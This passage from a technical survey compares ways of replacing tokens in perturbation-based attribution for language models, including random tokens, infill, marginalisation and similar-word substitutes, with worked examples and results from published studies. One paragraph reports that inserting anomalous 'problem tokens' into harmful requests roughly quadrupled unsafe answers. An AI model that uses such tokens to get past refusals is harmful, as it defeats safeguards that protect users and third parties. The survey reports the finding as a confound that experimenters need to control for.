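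The choice between these definitions matters a lot when an experiment replaces many tokens at once. With eleven random tokens in a prompt, the chance of including at least one problem token is about 5% at Land and Bartolo's rate and 65% at Tang and colleagues' rate. But a model may miscount the letters of a token and still process it normally, and even a failure to repeat a fragment exactly is weak evidence that the fragment will disrupt how the model processes the rest of the prompt.

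In a more relevant test, Tang and colleagues replaced each problem token with ordinary smaller tokens that spell the same string. The negative log-likelihood of the next 32 tokens fell by 3.8% on average. Problem tokens of this broader kind therefore disturb the model's predictions of the text that follows, though usually not by much.

Some tokens in the vocabulary behave like placeholders because their embeddings are almost zero. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) examined 291 public model repositories in *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models*. In 67 of them, including Llama-3.1-8B, they found tokens that ordinary text can produce but whose input embeddings have a length below one millionth, compared with about 1 for a normal token. If a token never appears in the training text, weight decay, a common training setting, shrinks its embedding a little at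 every step. Drawing one of these tokens as a replacement is practically the same as overwriting the embedding with zeros, although the experimenter would record it as a random word.

An experimenter can filter out many of these cases in advance. Liu and colleagues convert each suspicious token to text and back, and keep it only if the same token returns. The same check would remove unreachable tokens from a list of substitutes. Drawing from the tokenizer's list rather than from the rows of the embedding table also helps, since developers often pad the table with unused rows (from 50,257 to 50,304 in one example from Liu and colleagues). Filtering changes the replacement distribution, so the experimenter should report the filtering with the results.

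### Arguments for random tokens

A uniform draw needs only the vocabulary and a random number generator, while infill needs a second language model, whose predictions then affect the result. If that model gives "Texas" a much higher probability than other tokens after "The capital of", the perturbation effect of "France" mostly measures the difference between "France" and "Texas". Repeating the experiment also requires the same version of the second model.

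A fixed rule for random sampling keeps the researcher from picking individual replacements, though the researcher still chooses the rule. When picking by hand, someone who expects "France" to matter could unintentionally choose a replacement that makes the effect large, such as "Italy" rather than "Gaul".

The main advantage of random tokens is that the draw does not depend on the original token or its context. If two prompts differ only in the country they name and have the same target answer, replacing the country gives them the same average score. Any difference between their average perturbation effects therefore comes from the original prompts. With infill, the substitute depends on the surrounding words, which often reveal much of the original's meaning. A model that fills the gap in "Paris is the capital of ___" will nearly always return "France", so the measured effect will be close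 to zero even if the word matters a lot. A random token carries no information about the original, although the surrounding words may still imply it.

### Arguments against random tokens

Random tokens usually make the text ungrammatical. Miglani and colleagues point out that a tokenizer can split "spending" into "sp" and "ending". Replacing "ending" with a random token leaves "sp" attached to something unrelated, so the model loses the word and also has to process a string that is not a word.

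A random token can make the input out-of-distribution, and part of the perturbation effect then comes from this disturbance rather than from the loss of the original token. In *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020) report a similar problem with a padding token. A sentiment classifier gave "It's also, clearly, great fun" a probability of 0.979 for the correct class, and 0.890 when the padding token replaced the second comma. A comma has little to do with sentiment, so most of this drop probably comes from the disturbance. Kim and colleagues argue that neural networks tend to be less confident about out-of-distribution inputs, which makes unimportant tokens look important. The same reasoning applies to random tokens.

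One can try to measure the disturbance by replacing a token that should not matter. If random tokens in place of "The" lower the probability of "Paris" from 0.90 to 0.80, subtracting this drop of 0.10 from the effect of 0.76 for "France" gives 0.66. But this correction assumes that a random token does the same harm at every position, and one in the middle of a split word probably does more harm than one at the start of the sentence. Equal harm at every position would raise all the scores by the same amount and leave the ranking of tokens unchanged, so only the uneven part of the disturbance distorts an attribution.

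A random token can also give the model an accidental cue. Replacing "France" with "Louvre" would point to Paris, though such draws are rare when the output is one specific word. Accidental cues are more common for broader outputs, because many tokens carry some sentiment, suggest a language or look like code. In *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined the vocabulary that GPT-4o shares with GPT-5 and gpt-oss. Of its Chinese tokens with more than two characters, 773 (46.6%) came from pornography, gambling sites and similar material. GPT-4.1 could repeat only 51.7% of these tokens, compared with 96.7% of normal Chinese ones, and Zhang and colleagues observe that the models tend to answer such tokens with related ones. A uniform draw from the vocabulary would select one of the 773 about once in 260 attempts.

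Experiments on safety behaviour need particular care. Tang and colleagues inserted problem tokens into 1,000 harmful requests per model and found unsafe answers in 23.4% of cases, compared with 6.1% when they substituted ordinary tokens that spell the same strings. If an experimenter replaced a word in a harmful request and the model stopped refusing, the cause could be an unusual token rather than the missing word.

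The disturbance also depends on how the model was trained. BERT's training data included random replacements, about eight in a text of 512 tokens, so it could learn to discount tokens that did not fit. A next-token model has seen typing errors and garbled web pages, but it is always trained to continue the text as it stands, so it probably relies more on "rastructure" to predict what comes next. The same substitute is therefore less foreign to BERT than to a GPT model. This advantage is limited, because an experiment may replace 30% of the tokens instead of 1.5%, and fine-tuning may weaken what BERT learned. Still, evidence from BERT is not enough to establish how random tokens affect current chatbots, and Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh note that research on evaluating explanations has concentrated on gap-filling models.

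### ReAGent's comparison of replacements

Zhao and Shan (2024), in *ReAGent*, directly compared random tokens, random tokens of the same part of speech and infill on next-token models. Their attribution method, ReAGent, needs only the probabilities that a model outputs. It works like this:

1. Give each token in the prompt a random starting score.
2. Choose 30% of the tokens at random and replace them with predictions from RoBERTa.
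3. Measure $\Delta p$, the drop in the probability of the target token.
4. Add $\ln\frac{1 + \Delta p}{1 - \Delta p}$ to the running score of every replaced token, and subtract the same amount from all the others.
5. Apply softmax to the running scores, so that the final scores sum to 1.
6. Replace the 70% of tokens with the lowest scores. If the target is still among the model's three likeliest next tokens, stop. Otherwise return to step 2.

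For example, if the replacements lower the probability of the target by 0.6, each replaced token gains $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ and every other token loses 1.39. An unimportant token gets undeserved credit when the method replaces it together with an important one, but this should even out over many rounds. Zhao and Shan average the results of three runs.

They tested six models, three from the GPT family and three from Meta's OPT family, with between 350 million and 6.7 billion parameters. To measure faithfulness, they used soft versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency. For comprehensiveness, they set a random share of the numbers in each token's embedding to zero, with a larger share for tokens with higher importance scores. For sufficiency, they kept a larger share of the numbers for those tokens. They then measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed, and reported the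 logarithm of the result relative to the result for randomly assigned importance scores. A value of zero is no better than chance, and higher values are better.

The table gives their results for the three kinds of replacement, in the order infill / random / same part of speech.

| Model | Average steps before stopping | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-354M | 244 / 4,041 / 2,154 | 2.358 / 1.950 / 1.350 | 2.269 / 5.578 / 2.028 |
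| GPT2-1.5B | 239 / 4,379 / 2,434 | 1.215 / 1.344 / 0.039 | 5.105 / 8.173 / 3.419 |
| GPT-J-6B | 364 / 3,126 / 2,105 | 1.593 / 0.943 / 1.758 | 2.739 / 6.908 / 3.217 |
| OPT-350M | 108 / 3,776 / 1,554 | 1.483 / 1.527 / 2.055 | 3.141 / 3.947 / 1.723 |
| OPT-1.3B | 265 / 4,291 / 2,642 | 0.812 / 1.141 / 0.865 | 4.657 / 7.511 / 3.308 |
| OPT-6.7B | 259 / 4,878 / 2,810 | 0.876 / 0.884 / 1.825 | 7.486 / 9.426 / 4.725 |

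Infill was far faster on every model. On GPT2-354M, it stopped after an average of 244 steps, while random tokens took 4,041. But random tokens scored higher than infill in 10 of the 12 faithfulness comparisons, including all six for comprehensiveness. Tokens of the same part of speech scored higher than infill in only five.

Zhao and Shan write in a footnote that the two alternatives "empirically perform poorly". This fairly describes the alternatives' speed, but not the faithfulness scores for random tokens. The appendix claims more carefully that the alternatives do not bring "consistently higher faithfulness". This is literally true, since random tokens lost two comparisons, but it gives little idea of how often they won.

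The sufficiency results are nearly even. Random tokens did better in four of the six comparisons, by 0.008 to 0.329, and worse in the other two, by 0.408 and 0.650, so infill has a slightly higher average. Zhao and Shan also varied ReAGent's settings on GPT2-354M, which alone moved sufficiency between 1.752 and 2.406. The lead in comprehensiveness is much larger, averaging about 2.7 points.

Part of that lead could come from the number of steps. Each round adds to the running scores, so the gap between important and unimportant tokens tends to grow, and when the gap is large, softmax puts nearly all the weight on a few tokens. The soft comprehensiveness test then erases those tokens almost completely, whereas evenly spread scores would damage every token only slightly. Random tokens may have scored well because the method ran about 17 times longer on GPT2-354M. However, Zhao and Shan report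 that the infill scores settled early in the run, which suggests that more steps would not have helped infill as much.

The maximum number of steps is 3,000 in the table's caption but 5,000 in a footnote. Only the higher limit is compatible with the average of 4,878 steps for the random runs on OPT-6.7B, so many of those runs must have hit the limit without meeting the stopping condition. Zhao and Shan do not specify whether the check in step 6 also used random tokens in these runs. If it did, the model had to predict the target from a prompt that was 70% random tokens, and the long runs would partly reflect a harder test rather than slower learning of the scores.

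The faithfulness metric also doesn't show which replacement is better, because it zeroes parts of embeddings, an unusual perturbation that matches neither infill nor random tokens. A high score means that the attribution predicts how the model responds to partly zeroed embeddings. Finding out how the model responds to a different word requires a different test.

### Results against gradient methods

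The standard version of ReAGent, with infill, did well against three gradient-based methods, which measure how quickly the output changes as the embeddings change. The table shows averages over the six models on three datasets. A LongRA prompt might mention Japan, add an irrelevant sentence and lead up to the word "Tokyo". TellMeWhy contains questions about why a character in a short story did something, and in WikiBio the model continues a biography. Each cell gives comprehensiveness followed by sufficiency.

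| Method | LongRA | TellMeWhy | WikiBio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAGent | 5.40 / 1.14 | 4.50 / 1.02 | 1.98 / 1.09 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.87 / 0.45 | 1.54 / 0.05 | 1.38 / 0.77 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.10 / −0.12 | 1.89 / −0.03 | 0.11 / 0.51 |
| Input × gradient | 1.42 / 0.03 | 1.46 / −0.22 | 0.49 / −0.08 |

ReAGent's average lead on WikiBio comes from the OPT models. Integrated gradients beat it on both measures for all three GPT models. A metric that zeroes embeddings might favour integrated gradients, which compares the input with embeddings of zeros. ReAGent still won most comparisons, which makes its lead somewhat more convincing.

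Zhao and Shan also ran a test on GPT2-354M that does not perturb the embeddings, checking whether the top-ranked tokens in LongRA prompts included the word that the answer depends on. The top-ranked tokens included it every time with gradient SHAP, in 98.7% of cases with integrated gradients, in 93.0% with ReAGent and in only 47.1% with input × gradient. ReAGent's selections were the most likely to exclude the prompt's irrelevant sentence, with 71.0% containing nothing from it, compared with 59.2% for gradient SHAP, 50.3% for integrated gradients and 47.1% for input × gradient.

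### Random noise on newer models

In *Noiser*, Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues (2025) used the same soft metrics on newer Qwen, Gemma and Llama models with up to 9 billion parameters. They argue that replacing tokens can push inputs out of distribution, so they add random noise to the embeddings instead. For each token, their method finds the largest amount of noise that leaves the model's top prediction unchanged. It then applies the smallest of these amounts to each token in turn and records the drop in the target's probability.

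Averaged over the six models, Noiser scored 5.07 on LongRA, compared with 3.01 for occlusion, which blocks out parts of the input, and 2.58 for the best gradient method. These scores combine comprehensiveness and sufficiency, so they are not comparable with ReAGent's separate figures. The metric may also favor Noiser, because both make small random changes to embeddings. The results support limiting the size of a perturbation, but Ghasemi Madani and colleagues did not test random tokens, so it remains unclear whether ReAGent's pattern holds on newer models.

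## Substitutes that fit the context

Between "The capital of" and "is", an infilling model mostly proposes places, so the altered prompt usually reads like ordinary text.

Marginalisation uses all of the model's guesses instead of a single one. It sets the replacement distribution $q$ to each token's probability in context. If $x_{\setminus i}$ is the input without the token at position $i$, the average score is

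$$\bar{f}_i = \sum_{t'} P(t' \mid x_{\setminus i})\, f(x_{i \leftarrow t'})$$

and the perturbation effect is still $f(x) - \bar{f}_i$.

Suppose the infilling model gives "France" a probability of 0.4, "Italy" 0.3, "Spain" 0.2 and "Gaul" 0.1. With the earlier values of P(Paris), the average is 0.4 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.425, so the effect is 0.475.

That is little more than half the effect of swapping in "Italy", mainly because 40% of the weight falls on "France" itself, which changes nothing. If the experimenter excludes "France" and rescales the other probabilities to sum to 1, the average drops to 0.108 and the effect rises to 0.79. In general, if the infilling model gives the original token a probability of $p$, then

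$$\Delta_{\text{with original}} = (1 - p)\,\Delta_{\text{without original}}$$

Here that is 0.6 × 0.79 ≈ 0.475. If $p$ is 0.99, the effect on a probability cannot exceed 0.01, however much the model relies on the token.

### Input marginalization and OLM

Two groups proposed this kind of averaging for text classifiers in 2020, both with BERT as the infilling model. Kim and colleagues call their version input marginalization. For each token, it works like this:

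1. Put the mask token in its place and run BERT, which gives every vocabulary entry a probability of standing there.
2. Keep only the candidates whose probability is above a threshold $\sigma$. The original token can be one of them.
3. Insert each remaining candidate, run the classifier and record the probability of the target class.
4. Average these probabilities, using BERT's probabilities as weights and dividing by the sum of the weights.
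5. Convert the original probability and the average to log-odds, $\log_2 \frac{p}{1-p}$, and subtract the second from the first.

In the running example, the log-odds fall from 3.17 to −0.44, which gives a score of 3.61. Excluding "France" would raise it to 6.21.

Without the threshold, the classifier would have to run 30,522 times for each token. A threshold of $10^{-5}$ left 791 candidates on average, and the resulting scores had a correlation of 0.9999 with the full calculation. Even a threshold of $10^{-3}$, which left only 33 candidates, gave a correlation of 0.993. Always keeping the top 100 candidates gave a slightly lower correlation, 0.982. A threshold is more efficient because the classifier runs only a few times at positions where only one or two words fit.

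Kim and colleagues compared input marginalization with replacing each token by the padding token. In film reviews, words that human annotators had marked as neutral scored 0.053 on average with input marginalization and 0.175 with padding. The researchers take the lower score as a sign of accuracy. But many neutral words, such as "to" and punctuation marks, are easy to predict from the context, so their scores would be low even if the classifier relied on them.

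In *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, Harbecke and Alt (2020) call their version OLM. It subtracts probabilities instead of log-odds and draws 100 substitutes per token from BERT instead of going through a list. They motivate it with an imaginary classifier that labels all ungrammatical text as negative. Deleting almost any word from "It's a masterpiece" would flip the prediction, while deleting words from a negative review would change nothing, so the scores would reflect how the classifier treats grammar rather than what the words mean.

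One of their real examples is the review "forced, familiar and thoroughly condescending". BERT's substitutes for "forced" included "warm", "beautiful" and "wonderful", and with each of these the classifier gave the review a nearly 100% probability of being positive. OLM therefore gave "forced" a high score, but neither deletion nor any of the gradient methods they tried did.

Harbecke and Alt also propose OLM-S, the standard deviation of the output over the same substitutes. It measures how sensitive the prediction is to which token is at that position, so it does not depend on the original token. In the running example it is 0.42, whether the prompt names France, Italy, Spain or Gaul.

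OLM's scores had an average correlation with deletion scores of 0.60 on a natural language inference task, 0.52 on film reviews and 0.25 on judging whether sentences are grammatical. The low correlation on the grammar task makes sense because deleting a word can make a sentence ungrammatical and so change the correct answer. These correlations show that the choice of replacement strongly affects the scores, but not which scores are better, and Harbecke and Alt acknowledge that there is no general test for that. They also note that BERT's substitutes are not always grammatical and may not make sense for the task.

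### The probabilistic attribution score

For a next-token model, which cannot use the words after a gap, one solution is to borrow a gap-filling model, as ReAGent does with RoBERTa. In *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues instead compute the infill probabilities from the model they want to explain. Their score for token $i$ is

$$A_i = \ln \frac{P(r \mid x)}{P(r \mid x_{\setminus i})}$$

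where $r$ is the whole response. The numerator is the response's probability given the full prompt, and the denominator is its average probability over all the tokens that could stand at position $i$. For "France" and the response "Paris", the score is ln(0.90/0.425) ≈ 0.75, which means that "Paris" is about 2.1 times as likely with "France" in the prompt as with that token marginalised away.

A next-token model directly provides the probability of "France" after "The capital of", but not its probability given that "is" comes next. Bayes' rule supplies the missing step:

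$$P(t' \mid x_{<i}, x_{>i}) = \frac{P(t' \mid x_{<i})\, P(x_{>i} \mid x_{<i}, t')}{\sum_{v} P(v \mid x_{<i})\, P(x_{>i} \mid x_{<i}, v)}$$

Here $x_{<i}$ and $x_{>i}$ are the parts of the prompt before and after the gap. The calculation multiplies the probability of each candidate after the earlier words by the probability of the later words given that candidate, then divides by the total so that the results sum to 1. The invented numbers below reproduce the infill probabilities of the running example, assuming all other tokens have negligible products.

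| Candidate | Probability after "The capital of" | Probability that "is" follows | Product | Infill probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.016 | 0.4 |
| Italy | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.012 | 0.3 |
| Spain | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.008 | 0.2 |
| Gaul | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.004 | 0.1 |

*Syntactic Structure Distillation Pretraining For Bidirectional Encoders* (2020) had used the same step for a different purpose. It gives an example where the later words matter more. After "The dogs by the window", "bark" is a likely next word, but "chase" and "fight" fit much better if "the cat" follows the gap.

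The calculation takes a lot of compute because every candidate needs its own run through the rest of the prompt and the response. A 20-token prompt and a vocabulary of 128,256 would require about 2.6 million runs. Shilpika and colleagues suggest including only the most probable candidates, and Kim and colleagues' results suggest that this would lose little accuracy. But BERT ranks candidates in a single run using the whole context, whereas a shortlist from a next-token model would rely on the earlier words alone and could leave out a candidate that only the later words make likely.

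If training on masked text has worked well, a model's output for a masked prompt should already equal this average, so the sum is unnecessary. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) relies on a similar property in a diffusion language model, which generates text by filling in masks. Through training, the mask token comes to represent "no information at this position".

The score has a second interpretation, which follows from the definition of conditional probability:

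$$A_i = \ln \frac{P(x_i \mid x_{\setminus i}, r)}{P(x_i \mid x_{\setminus i})}$$

The score is also the log of the factor by which the response raises the probability of the original token. Someone who sees "The capital of ___ is" would give "France" a probability of 0.4. After also seeing the answer "Paris", they would raise it to 0.36/0.425 ≈ 0.85, and ln(0.85/0.4) is again 0.75. The score therefore measures how much knowing either the token or the response raises the probability of the other. Since no probability can exceed 1, the score is at most $\ln(1/p)$, where $p$ is the original token's infill probability. This maximum is 0.92 when $p$ is 0.4 and 0.01 when $p$ is 0.99.

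Shilpika and colleagues tested 8 models of 137 million to 1.7 billion parameters on 7 prompts, including the misleading question "What year did Albert Einstein visit Mars?". Besides the score, they computed the entropy of each token's infill distribution, $-\sum_{t'} q(t') \ln q(t')$, which is low when few tokens fit the gap. Tokens with scores near zero mostly had low entropy, while those with large positive or negative scores had higher entropy. Part of this pattern follows from the score's ceiling, because a token that the context nearly determines cannot have a large positive score.

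The two oldest models, GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, had more tokens with both a near-zero score and high entropy. Shilpika and colleagues interpret these tokens as a sign of poor training. They can also be harmless. In "On Tuesday the surfer woke up early", for example, many days would fit and the choice matters little. But all the models ran on the same prompts, so harmless tokens alone do not explain why the older models had more of them.

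Scores also depended on how the tokenizer split words. The label "Question", a single token, scored highly, but "Passage", which the models split into two pieces, scored lower. "Sentence" scored highly except in GPT-Neo, which splits it. Each piece of a split word makes the other easy to predict, so marginalising one piece will often restore it.

A negative score means that the substitutes make the response more likely on average than the original token does. When Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct gave a garbled answer about the launch of the Cassini space probe, the token "age" in "Passage" had a negative score, and the model gave the fragment "entence" a higher probability in that position. Changing the label to "Sentence" produced a coherent answer, and so did the nonsense word "Passentence". Negative scores are useful for finding candidates for a rewrite, but they only predict that the substitutes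 would make the original, garbled response more likely.

Shilpika and colleagues also compared the score with five other attribution methods on six of the models. In most cases it was the best or close to the best on the four faithfulness measures, though seven prompts are too few to establish a ranking.

### When the context gives the token away

Pham, Bui and colleagues argue in *Double Trouble* (2021) that input marginalization gives predictable words scores near zero, however important they are to the classifier. One of their examples is "A group of people prepare hot air balloons for takeoff", which contradicts a second sentence about preparing cars for racing. BERT gives "hot" a probability of 0.9997, "air" 0.988 and "balloons" 0.963, so marginalizing any one of them mostly puts the same word back.

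BERT's top candidate was the original word for 49% of the words in film reviews, 59% in sentence pairs and 65% in MultiRC, a question-answering dataset with much longer texts. In these cases, BERT gave the original word an average probability of between 0.81 and 0.86. Pham and colleagues conclude that the score of such a word can be at most about 0.19.

That limit applies to differences in probability, and it is much looser for a confident classifier on the log-odds scale that input marginalization uses. If the original prediction has a probability of 0.9996 and BERT restores the word with probability 0.81, the score can still reach 9.2. But for a word as predictable as "hot", it can reach only about 0.8, so the criticism holds for the most predictable words.

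Pham and colleagues then replaced the weights in the classifier's last layer with random ones, which should change any explanation of its predictions. The scores for "hot", "air" and "balloons" stayed near zero in all three attempts. Across all words in the film reviews, 62% of the scores from input marginalization changed sign, compared with 71% for deletion. The average difference is modest, but a score that stays the same for every classifier can't help explain the one being studied.

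Pham and colleagues also found a flaw in the evidence for input marginalization. Kim and colleagues had tested the method by replacing the highest-ranked words with BERT's substitutes and tracking how quickly the classifier's confidence fell. Pham and colleagues repeated this test and added a version that deletes the words instead. The table shows the area under the confidence curve, where lower is better.

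| Dataset | How the test removes words | Input marginalization | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | BERT's substitutes | 0.492 | 0.507 |
| Film reviews | Deletion | 0.473 | 0.424 |
| Sentence pairs | BERT's substitutes | 0.282 | 0.333 |
| Sentence pairs | Deletion | 0.391 | 0.251 |

Each method wins when the test removes words the way the method does. Under two versions of ROAR, the remove-and-retrain test, deletion did significantly better in one of six comparisons, and the other five showed no significant difference.

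Natural substitutes brought so little benefit partly because deleting a single word does not disturb these classifiers much. It lowered their accuracy by 1.1 to 4.9 points, whereas LIME, which removes about half the words at once, lowered it by 16 to 26 points. Filling LIME's gaps with BERT's top candidates improved its ROAR results but did not bring its scores closer to the words human annotators had highlighted. Infill therefore seems more useful when an experiment replaces many words.

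Excluding the original token would stop BERT from restoring it. Pham and colleagues reject this because the remaining candidates may have almost no probability, so the text would be out-of-distribution again. For "hot", the next candidate is "compressed", with a probability of 0.0001. The objection is much weaker for "France" in the running example, where the other candidates have a combined probability of 0.6. Reporting $p$ next to each score would also let readers tell whether a low score might come from the token being restored from context.

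Another option is to marginalise a whole phrase, so that "hot" can't be predicted from "air balloons". Kim and colleagues extend their formula to two tokens by filling the first gap and then predicting the second given the first. But with 791 candidates per position, two tokens would need about 626,000 runs. *Using Interpretation Methods for Model Enhancement*, which uses these scores to train classifiers, therefore replaces all the important words together and computes one score for the group.

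### Errors and biases of the infilling model

Kim and colleagues found that the scores change with the infilling model even when the classifier stays the same. With standard BERT, the words "film" and "movie" in film reviews scored 0.256 and 0.631. After the researchers trained BERT further on reviews, the scores fell to 0.007 and 0.321. They see this as an improvement, since neither word expresses an opinion. But a model trained on many film reviews can probably predict "film" more easily, which would lower the score without any change in how the classifier uses the word.

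An infilling model can also get the probabilities wrong. *ExplainerPFN* (2026) notes that conditional methods in general inherit the errors of whatever model estimates the probabilities. The size of the error is usually unknown because nobody knows the true probabilities of natural text. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024), a thesis, avoids this problem by using sentences from an artificial grammar, for which exact probabilities are available. The predictions of small BERT-like models trained on these sentences accounted for about 93% of the variation in the exact log-probabilities of masked tokens. Errors are likely to be larger for kinds of text that were rare in the infilling model's training data.

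Shilpika and colleagues use the model being explained for infill, which removes the influence of a second model. The probabilities can still be wrong, but the errors then come from the model under study. The model can also still predict the original token from its context, so this method does not address Pham and colleagues' main criticism.

### Respecting or breaking the correlation

A more basic objection is that the substitute should not depend on the context at all. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) make this argument about Shapley values in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*. A Shapley value is a feature's average contribution over all the orders in which one could reveal the features to a model. At each step, the method averages over the features that are still hidden. A conditional average draws them from their distribution given the revealed features, while an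 interventional average draws them from their overall distribution, regardless of what has been revealed.

Their example is a model with two inputs, each 0 or 1, which always match in the data. The output equals the first input, and the model ignores the second. Suppose both inputs are 1. Before either is revealed, the expected output is 0.5. Under conditional averaging, revealing the second input alone shows that the first must also be 1, which raises the expected output to 1 and gives the second input a credit of 0.5. If the first input is already revealed, the second adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives the ignored input a Shapley value of 0.25. Under interventional averaging, its value is 0 because revealing it never changes the expected output.

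Janzing and colleagues justify the interventional average with a causal argument. The inputs of a program cause its output, whatever the causal relations between the things they describe. Someone who sets one input by hand leaves the others alone, so the others should keep their usual distribution:

$$E[Y \mid do(X_T = x_T)] = E[f(x_T, X_{\bar{T}})]$$

Here $T$ is the set of inputs held fixed, $\bar{T}$ is the rest, and $do$ marks an intervention instead of an observation. For a single token, this amounts to drawing a token at random, weighted by frequency.

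When an experiment replaces one token and keeps the rest, the conditional average makes a different mistake in Janzing and colleagues' example. Given the second input, the first must be 1, so the replacement always matches the original and the first input's measured effect is 0, even though the output depends only on that input. An independent draw would change the first input half the time and give an effect of 0.5. The second input, which the model ignores, has an effect of 0 either way. So infill does not credit tokens that the model ignores, but it can fail to credit tokens that the model uses, as Pham and colleagues observed with "hot air balloons".

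Either average can be written in causal notation, so the notation doesn't determine which one to use. Pham and colleagues also write input marginalization with a $do$, because they define the intervention as a realistic removal of the word. Both procedures replace the token and measure a real effect on the output, but they use different replacements.

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) reply that the interventional average is suited to explaining how a particular model uses its inputs, while the conditional average is suited to learning which inputs carry information about the outcome.

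Chen and colleagues illustrate the first question with a model that predicts whether borrowers will default. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, set them to their average values in that order and recorded the predicted risk. The risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This was almost inevitable, because for a linear model a feature's interventional Shapley value is exactly the change in the score from setting that feature to its average. The result still shows which ranking an applicant would need in order to change the model's decision.

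For the second question, Chen and colleagues simulated a cancer drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They fitted a sparse linear model, which tends to use one gene from a correlated group and leave out the others. The conditional ranking found more of the 40 genes because it gave some credit to genes that the model had left out. This is useful here because a biologist wants to learn about the genes, not the model. But the interventional ranking also improved when they fitted a model that spreads its weights over correlated genes, so changing the average is not the only solution.

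For text, the interventional question is whether the model's output depends on a word, and the conditional question is how much the word adds to what the rest of the text already reveals. Chen and colleagues consider the interventional average better for most explanations, where the aim is to understand the model itself. However, *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) points out that this average creates unrealistic inputs and forces the model to extrapolate. This problem is particularly serious for text, where most words fit very few contexts.

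*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) states that the two averages agree only when the features are independent. Neighbouring words are almost never independent. In the running example, infill gives "France" an effect of 0.475, compared with 0.76 for uniform random tokens. Part of that gap is disturbance from stray tokens, and part is information about the country that "The capital of ___ is" already provides, but the size of each part can't be determined from either number alone.

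## Semantically similar substitutes and matched prompts

An experimenter can also choose a substitute based on its relation to the original word, instead of drawing one at random or letting a model fill the gap. The term "semantically similar" covers three such relations. A synonym keeps the information in the original word. A nearest neighbour has a similar embedding, which does not guarantee a similar meaning. A matched counterpart is the same kind of word but conveys different information. In the running example, "Gaul" is roughly a synonym of "France" and "Italy" is a matched counterpart.

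### Synonyms

Swapping in a synonym tests whether the answer depends on the wording. Suppose "France" had a perfect synonym, and swapping it in left P(Paris) at 0.90, an effect of zero. Replacing "France" with "Italy" would still lower the probability to 0.01. A null result with a synonym therefore shows that the answer is robust to wording, but it doesn't show that the word is unimportant.

An effect above zero is harder to interpret. "Gaul" lowers the probability by 0.30, perhaps because it is rarer or because it isn't quite a synonym. The chief city of Roman Gaul was Lugdunum, now Lyon, so a model that moves some probability away from "Paris" may be giving a sensible answer to a slightly different question.

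*CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for finding the components behind a model's behaviour, has separate settings for edits that change the answer, such as swapping one named entity for another, and edits that preserve it, such as paraphrases. Users need an answer-changing edit to find the components, and can then use an answer-preserving edit to check that those components still matter after a superficial change. If a user tries to search with a paraphrase, the software logs a warning or stops, because two prompts with the same answer leave no difference to trace.

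### Nearest neighbours

The usual measure of closeness between two embeddings $u$ and $v$ is cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\, \lVert v \rVert}$$

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A nearest-neighbour substitute is the token with the highest cosine similarity to the original, and it is often another spelling of it. Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, found clusters of variants such as "cat", "Cat" and "cats" in the embeddings of many open models. Related words such as "cat" and "dog" were less similar to each other than these variants were.

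Many tokens in a vocabulary differ from another token only in spacing, capitalisation or a plural ending. In *On the Effect of (Near) Duplicate Subwords in Language Modelling*, Schäfer, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found that such tokens made up 35% of the vocabulary of Llama 1 and 2, 43% of GPT-4's and 46% of Claude 2.1's.

Replacing a token with a near-duplicate, such as "now" with "Now", can change the information in a prompt. Schäfer and colleagues tested how interchangeable such pairs are by training small GPT-style models. In one experiment, they gave every token an exact duplicate and chose between the two at random throughout the training text. The embeddings of a token and its duplicate reached an average cosine similarity of about 0.8, so the models largely learned that the two were equivalent, though they needed roughly 17% more data to perform as well. In another experiment,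 they merged the real near-duplicates into single tokens, and performance became considerably worse. Real variants therefore carry information that exact duplicates do not. For example, a capital letter can mark the start of a sentence or a name.

A word's nearest neighbour can be its opposite, because opposites occur in much the same contexts. *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (2016) gives the examples "east" and "west", and "expensive" and "inexpensive". It proposes adjusting trained word vectors to reflect known synonyms and antonyms. According to the literature review in *Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026), the problem persists in the embeddings of newer models, where "hot" and "cold" can look as similar as synonyms.

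Many tokens have no close neighbour. *LLaCO* (2026) reports that the average cosine similarity between a token's input embedding and its nearest neighbour ranged from 0.23 to 0.49 across eight models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. That is well above the 0.02 or 0.03 of an average pair, but far below the 0.8 that Schäfer and colleagues measured for exact duplicates. Guha also found some models, mostly smaller ones, in which the average pair has a similarity of between 0.1 and 0.9. A fixed threshold would therefore not work for every model, because a cosine of 0.4 can be unusually high in one and below average in another.

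Replacing words with their nearest neighbours in embedding space can change the spelling of one word, reverse the meaning of another and replace a third with something barely related. If "hot" becomes "Hot" and "expensive" becomes "inexpensive", the second swap will probably have a larger effect even if the model relies on both words equally. The ranking of words by importance then partly reflects which neighbours each word has in the embedding table. At least one attribution method for black-box models chooses substitutes this way. Experimenters can reduce the problem by excluding tokens that differ only in case, spacing or plural endings, and by printing the substitutes next to the scores.

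### Matched counterparts

A matched counterpart hides the effect of whatever the two words have in common. Suppose the logit of "Paris" gets 3 points because the prompt names a country and another 4 because the country is France. Replacing "France" with "Italy" removes only the 4, while replacing it with "ladder" removes all 7. An experimenter who uses only "Italy" would miss the 3 points, although the model can't rank capitals above other words without them.

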